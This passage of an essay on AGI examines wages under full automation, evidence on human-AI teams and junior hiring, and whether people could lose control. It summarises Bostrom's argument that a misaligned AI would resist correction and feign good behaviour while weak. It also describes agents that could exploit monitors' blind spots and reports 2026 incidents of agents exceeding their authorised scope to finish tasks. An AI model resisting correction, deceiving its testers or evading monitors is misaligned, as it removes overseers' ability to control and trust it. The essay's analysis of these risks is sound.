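The 20 and 5 years are assumptions that, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), match the range the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave for the arrival of AGI. The results also show wages collapsing while people can still do some things that machines can't. Automation pushes people out of some tasks, while investment in new equipment makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. If automation goes much faster than investment, there are too many people for the remaining tasks, and some have to compete with machines directly. Wages can therefore collapse even if machines never learn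 to do everything, though in the last scenario the collapse is temporary.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where the process would end. He assumes that machines can do any work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computation, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which doesn't have to. Energy, food and science are probably bottlenecks, and hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In the model, machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

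Machines could also do the jobs in which people have a comparative advantage, meaning those at which people are least bad relative to machines. Suppose that only people produced energy. Output of everything else would grow with the supply of computing power, while the number of workers would limit the supply of energy. Energy would become so valuable that it would pay to use machines to produce it too. Ricardo's theory allows for this, because a very large country that trades with a small one may go on making both goods itself, and its costs then set the prices.

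Once machines do all the bottleneck work, a person's wage is

W = A × C

where A is what one unit of computing power can earn, and C is the number of units needed to replace that person in the job where replacing them takes most computation. This is the $2 limit again, with the price of computing power in place of the machine's cost. People whose jobs nobody has bothered to automate earn less than their own limit, since otherwise automating the job would pay.

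Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages end up no lower than before AGI. Workers could in principle withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If that were worth more than their wages outside, the market would not be using them efficiently. But Restrepo admits that this argument fails if workers also need scarce resources that the AGI economy wants. The horses that tractors displaced, for example, had no land to withdraw to. This also helps explain why Korinek and Suh's results are gloomier, since workers in their model need capital, and machines compete for it. Even if Restrepo is right about the total, some workers could lose heavily, especially if their last protected task suddenly becomes automatable.

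Both models leave out politics, and their assumptions may not come true. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computers. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.) Butler called the rich man "the true hundred-handed Gyges of the poets", but rich men in 1865 still had to pay other people, such as coachmen, for their work.

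### How long could computing power stay scarce?

The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at every job, because there will never be enough computing power to do everything. If every machine in the invoice example were busy with work worth $400 an hour, its owner would not rent it out for $4. Using a machine to replace the person would mean giving up $200 of other work, so the person could earn almost that much.

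The argument holds as long as computing power is scarce. Restrepo cites an estimate that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 for a human brain, that equals a million brains. Matching the brains of all eight billion people would take 13 doublings. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the stock of computing power in Nvidia's chips was doubling every ten months, and at that pace 13 doublings would take about 11 years. If a brain's work requires a thousand times as much computation, it would take about eight more years.

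Those years could matter a great deal to anyone now in mid-career. But a machine that earned $400 an hour and cost $4 to build and run would attract investment until its price fell, unless something such as a shortage of electricity prevented it. A permanent shortage might be worse for people in another way, because data centres might outbid them for energy and land.

### Work that people want from people

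The AI Impacts surveys leave out jobs in which being human is itself an advantage, but the number of such jobs matters a lot for employment. Chess programs have been stronger than any person for two decades, yet people still pay to watch the best human players.

Restrepo doubts that this preference is as strong as it seems. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI equaled the best in the world, knew its patient perfectly and never got tired. He also doubts that parents would deny a sick child better treatment because it lacked the human touch. This is persuasive about medicine, where people mainly want to get well, but less so where customers are paying specifically for a person to do something. Parents at a school concert want to hear their own children, even if a machine could play the violin better. No amount of computing power can supply that, so the machine's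 cost doesn't limit what they would pay.

But people often accept a cheaper substitute for something they like. Around 1930, films with recorded sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, although audiences still enjoyed live music. A preference for human work also protects a job only if customers can tell whether a person is doing it, which is easy with a waiter and hard with a translator. And performers' incomes are very unequal, since most people would rather watch the world champion than the player ranked 500th.

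### Do people add anything to a better machine?

People might also stay in work as partners of machines that are better than they are. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever partner did better alone.

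The result depended on which partner was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the team outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations.

Two tasks from one study show the difference. The AI was right 73% of the time on both. People identified birds from photographs with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, four percentage points below the AI alone. They would have scored the same by ignoring the AI in about two of every nine cases, chosen at random. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine, while people who are bad at it don't. If so, people who now improve a machine's results at a task will make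 them worse once the machine is better at the task than they are.

Teams seemed to do better at creating things, such as texts and pictures, than at choosing between fixed options, though their gain over the better partner could have been chance. Only three of the experiments gave each partner separate parts of the task in advance. That approach has since worked well in a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. An AI system decided which scans needed two radiologists and which needed only one, and marked suspicious areas. In 2025 the researchers reported that screening this way found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading. However, they didn't test the AI alone, and the system worked partly by giving the radiologists less to do.

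The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither partner can do alone, because those give no baseline.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these experiments were unfair to people. In a typical one, participants did 30 trials in a single session and never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback. In those conditions, human–AI teams did slightly better than the better partner alone (by 0.12 standard deviations), and in the rest they did slightly worse (by 0.17), but the estimates are uncertain enough that there may be no real difference. When the AI explained its answers, teams did clearly worse without feedback, but with feedback they tended to do better than either partner alone.

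None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies may explain the pattern. In three studies with detailed enough data, participants who had useful signals to go by learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were. This learning can only help so much, because a person who always agrees with the AI no longer makes the results worse but doesn't improve them either.

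Newer experiments with chatbots also give mixed results. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave nearly 1,300 people descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots given the descriptions directly named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people left to their usual methods. Those using chatbots often gave them too little information or failed to pick out the right suggestion. In the same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported on 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble who were developing product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The AI clearly helped people, but the experiment didn't show whether they improved on what the AI could do alone.

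### What happened to human-computer chess

Chess has the longest history of teams of people and computers. In 1998 Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which each had a computer to consult. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but this match ended 3–3. The defender of machines in *Erewhon* had feared that machines would make people's powers more equal in this way.

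In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters with computers. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and which lines to examine further. For some years people cited this as evidence that a person with a machine would always beat a machine alone. But the programs kept improving, and by the later 2010s a person who overruled the best of them was usually making a mistake. Correspondence chess still allows players to use programs, and nearly every game at the top now ends in a draw. That leaves hardly any room for human skill to show, although the draws may also mean that perfect play leads to a draw.

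People could still usefully help chess programs for perhaps fifteen years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Something similar may be happening in mathematics now, though the period could be shorter because general AI models are improving quickly.

Butler's idea of machines as limbs fits when a machine adds to what its owner can do, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI usually does. But when the AI is better at the task than the person, it would work better alone. The person can still own it, tell it what to do and take the blame when something goes wrong, but doesn't contribute any skill.

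### What has happened to jobs so far

Machines can't yet do most whole jobs better than people, as their results on freelance projects show, so employment figures can't test the models of full automation. They can show whether the process has begun. The most closely watched study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses monthly payroll records for between 3.5 and 5 million American workers and ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do.

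Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of general job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). That gap was 15% in July 2025. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

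Employers have mostly created this gap by hiring fewer beginners, not by dismissing people. Employment has fallen mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Young people have done worse in jobs that depend on written-down knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in jobs that depend on practice. We would expect roughly this pattern if AI were the cause, because it is weak at local knowledge.

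Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, instead blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring. The jobs people can do from home are largely the same ones AI can help with, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. They studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall in junior hiring when analysed separately. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

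Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the employment gap for young workers remains when they account for remote work and rising interest rates, and when they leave out technology companies. It shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the payroll data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they add that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the method of calculation. They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause.

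Other researchers have found no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay. Two years after ChatGPT appeared, they could rule out average effects on earnings or hours of more than about 2%. But their data end before companies had agents that could work alone for hours, and an average over all ages could hide a fall among beginners.

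The decline began before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it, and remote work or the economy probably did. But remote work in America has changed little since 2023 while the gap has kept widening, which makes it more likely that AI is now contributing.

If the cost of machines had begun to limit wages, we would expect pay to fall in the jobs exposed to AI, or employers to stop filling them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little change in base pay so far, and employers have cut back only on hiring beginners. The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* quotes Brynjolfsson as worrying about a labour market "quietly closing the on-ramp for people starting their careers". Employers who stop training beginners will run short of experienced staff in ten or fifteen years, unless machines can do that work by then.

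## Would losing the intellectual lead mean losing control?

People who could no longer earn much might still own the machines and vote on how to share what the machines produced, but only if owners and voters stayed in charge. Butler's fictional author in *Erewhon* expected people to lose control without any revolt, as the servant "glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". In his account, people come to need machines to live, and competition keeps owners from giving up their machines. At each stage people benefit from relying on machines a little more, so machines can gain power without seeking it and without anyone deciding to hand it over.

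However, people depend on many things that don't rule them. Billions would go hungry without synthetic fertiliser, but fertiliser makes no decisions. Dependence becomes subjection only when the thing people depend on, or whoever runs it, makes decisions they can't overrule. The steam engines of 1872 made no decisions, but AI agents already make small ones as they work, and competition gives companies a reason to let them make larger ones.

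In his 1863 letter Butler expected people to live like well-kept horses, because the machines would need them. He wrote that if every other animal in Great Britain died and foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be at least as badly off without people. This argument relies on the machines' self-interest, so it fails if they stop needing people. People would then have to rely on the machines' moral sense, which the novel's author thought it would never be safe to trust very far. Two modern arguments take up these dangers, one about machines with the wrong aims and the other about a society that no longer needs people.

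### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom set out the argument about aims in *Superintelligence* (2014). In outline:

1. A machine far more intelligent than people could gain enough of a lead in strategy and technology to get its way against everyone else, especially if it improved quickly.
2. Great intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so a machine would not acquire good aims just by becoming intelligent.
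3. Whatever its final aim, a machine can usually achieve more of it by staying switched on, keeping the same aim and acquiring resources.
4. A machine with aims that conflict with people's would therefore tend to resist correction and take resources that people need.

An aim here is only an outcome that a system's choices tend to produce, as a chess program's moves tend to produce checkmate. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine set to make as many paperclips as possible. It could endanger people without any hostility toward them, because they and everything they own contain material for paperclips.

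He also argued that such a machine might behave well while it was weak, because its makers would otherwise switch it off or change it. A good record in tests would then be poor evidence of how it would behave once it was strong.

Under the second premise, bad aims are possible but not necessarily likely. Developers train models on human writing and then reward the behaviour they want, so the models' aims may be close to the intended ones, but nobody knows how close they need to be. The third premise seems right as a tendency, though a system trained to finish a modest job and stop would have little use for more resources.

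The argument depends most on its first premise, which nobody can test yet. The machine would need a lead over every government and company, including those with nearly equal machines of their own. Such a lead is easier to imagine if recursive self-improvement takes off in one laboratory than if several companies stay within months of one another.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if no machine ever tried to take it. It gives two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and none of the systems can run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has been true of every society so far.

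In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. Businesses produce what people want because people have money, which they get mostly by working. If machines did the work, most of that money would go elsewhere, and businesses would produce for whoever received it.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but obedient machines would remove that worry. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that rely on machines to states funded by oil, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. Culture has had a similar safeguard. An ideology that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them, but machines could keep spreading it after they were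 gone.

People might try to use one system to repair another, for instance by taxing the owners of machines and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state, because people would depend on the government for their income just when it had stopped depending on them for taxes.

The paper distinguishes two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than now, but have little influence over what happens. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper compares people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, which is bleaker than Butler's comparison to well-kept horses.

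The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who are no longer needed will be ignored. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich countries court them. Norway has grown rich on oil since 1969 and is still among the most democratic countries in the world, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. People can therefore keep their influence after the need that helped to create it has gone. But working people support pensioners partly because they expect to become pensioners themselves. Norway still needs Norwegians as officials and soldiers, and no country has yet been able to manage without people altogether.

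The gradual argument also assumes uninterrupted technological progress. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies this as an assumption they share. If machines stopped improving while some essential work still required people, the people who did that work would keep some bargaining power.

| | Bostrom | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| How able machines must be | Far better than people at strategy | Better or cheaper than people at most work |
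| What their aims must be | In conflict with people's | Possibly just what their owners intended |
| How control passes | A machine takes it | People give it up in small steps |
| Why people don't prevent it | The machine outwits them | Whoever holds back loses to a competitor |
| What would prevent it | The right aims, or limits that hold | Ways for people to keep influence without being needed |

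Butler's account is much closer to the right-hand column. Preventing Bostrom's danger could make the other danger worse, because companies and governments would hand over more work, and sooner, to machines they could trust.

The argument that people would lose control gradually is easier to check as events unfold. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of national output AI produces, how many major company decisions it makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Employment figures don't yet show people losing their economic role, but they would show it late if companies delegated decisions to AI before cutting jobs.

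### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known reply to both arguments. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which is itself a large claim. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They argue that people are powerful because of their tools and institutions, not because their brains are much better than their ancestors' brains. A clever system with no bank account, no network access and no authority to sign anything has very little power, and people decide whether to grant it more.

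The follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that harm from AI comes when people put it to use, which can be long after a laboratory develops it. Regulators, customers and employers can set limits in between. An AI system couldn't remove many of those limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside it. For this reason, the guide argues that recursive self-improvement is unlikely to lead to superintelligence.

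Less able people often direct more able ones. Patients hire surgeons, and ministers with no scientific training run departments full of scientists. But readers have objected to online essays that separate intelligence from power. One comment on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that power goes to whoever is best placed to direct others, but argues that communities with more collective intelligence usually get their way against those with less. A reply to *Against intelligence*, on the forum LessWrong, argues that even if intelligence and power are weakly linked among people, the same need not be true of a machine far outside the human range. Differences in intelligence between people are small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees, and people control where chimpanzees can live.

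A patient can direct a surgeon because the patient can get a second opinion, see whether the operation worked, and sue. The surgeon also belongs to the same society and mostly wants the same things. When such checks lapse, servants sometimes take over. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of the governing to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace. In 751 one of them, Pippin, deposed the last of the kings and took the throne. He didn't need to be a superior being to do this, because he was already governing.

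The surgeon example supports Narayanan and Kapoor only as long as people can judge the work and dismiss whoever does it. Both become harder as machines improve. Few people can follow the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they could check it with a simple program. Nobody has a program that checks whether an economic policy or a battle plan is sound.

### Can institutions limit what machines do?

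According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor list many ways to control AI that don't require giving it good aims. These include auditing, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when something goes wrong, and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. In the guide, they say this kind of control doesn't seem particularly hard.

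A hypothetical example shows why they may be right about accidents. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, and one in ten thousand exceeds their authority, or a hundred a day. A monitor that catches 99% of these misses one a day. Adding a second monitor, equally good and fully independent, reduces that to one every hundred days. Ordinary security measures can then limit the damage.

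The calculation fails if the monitors share a blind spot, as two AI systems trained on similar data might. It also fails if the lapses aren't accidents, which is the case that worries Bostrom. An agent able to work out what the monitors miss could choose its actions to exploit those gaps.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls the view that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". She also objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too easily from claiming that AI's effects will arrive gradually to claiming that AI is like earlier technologies. Her objection seems sound, since gradual change can still produce something unlike what came before. Kulveit and colleagues reply instead that competition weakens limits on AI. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision is slower than a rival that doesn't, and a country may fear that its armed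 forces would face the same disadvantage.

Narayanan and Kapoor have made two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Models were approaching the best forecasters a year ago, and in June AI raised far more in donations than professional canvassers did. Giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests, so the donation result is some evidence against the prediction about persuasion but doesn't refute it.

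They also decline to look very far ahead, and consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent. Their case is therefore strongest for the next several years and for machines somewhat better than today's. It applies less to the much wider gap Butler had in mind.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents acted outside the scope their operators had authorised. This is some evidence that the limits leading companies set are weaker than the ones they could set, and that an agent can break through a barrier merely because it blocks its task. Such behaviour is a small version of Bostrom's third premise. But getting round a barrier to finish a task falls well short of seeking lasting power, and people later investigated and restricted the agents.

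The incidents also don't show how often this happens, because the public hears only about those that somebody noticed and reported. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that even the European duty to report has important gaps. This matters a good deal to the "normal technology" case, because institutions can't correct problems they don't hear about.

### Slowing down while it is still possible

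Butler was wrong to conclude in his letter that people who can't destroy every machine are already enslaved. People can control machines without abolishing them, as they do by setting speed limits for cars. Giving up machines altogether was safer for Erewhon, the country in Butler's novel, than it would be for any modern country, because Erewhon was hidden behind mountains and had no industrial rival close enough to take advantage.

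The 2026 calls, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, are more limited than Butler's. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed outside evaluators working within the AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

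Some companies did stop for a while. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The Press Trust of India reported that in September, after another incident, the company said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any testing or use in which they operated tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Meta held back its Muse model for months, according to a post by Alexandr Wang reproduced by ETV Bharat.

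A company that can stop training its most capable models has not lost control of them. The pauses also count against the strictest form of Butler's claim, that no owner can risk stopping. But the pauses were short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the model it rates "High" for self-improvement, about eight weeks after its September announcement, and Google released several models in the meantime.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose stronger measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they argue instead for resilience, making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. They object that extraordinary intervention tends to restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limits the freedom of people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government processes, according to Stephen Downes,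 who quotes them but doesn't share their view. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, which introduces an interview with Kulveit's co-author David Krueger, adds that enforcement would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business and favour firms with political connections. oliviahelens fears that slowing down would weaken a country's defences while its adversaries carried on.

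These are real drawbacks, and a government with sole control of the best machines would resemble the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues fear. But waiting for harm to happen is reasonable only when people can recover from it. If Bostrom is right, the first unmistakable evidence might come too late, and if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the harm might never come at a single moment that everybody recognises.

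Wang returned to the question on 22 and 23 November, after the Riemann proof. He warned that a machine a thousand times as intelligent as a person would be nearly impossible to control, and said that the choices of the next year would determine humanity's course. He called the idea that superintelligence is inevitable lazy thinking. He also cited the superintelligence accord that Meta and its main American rivals had signed, and Mark Zuckerberg's call for every laboratory to devote the vast majority of its computing power to serving customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

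Zuckerberg's proposal would make a sudden takeover less likely, because less computing power would go into building each successor. But it might hasten gradual disempowerment, since serving customers means putting more machines to work in more offices. The accord the companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary, according to MercoPress. In early December the pace of development therefore still depended mainly on what each company thought its rivals would do, much as Butler's author had said of the owners of engines.
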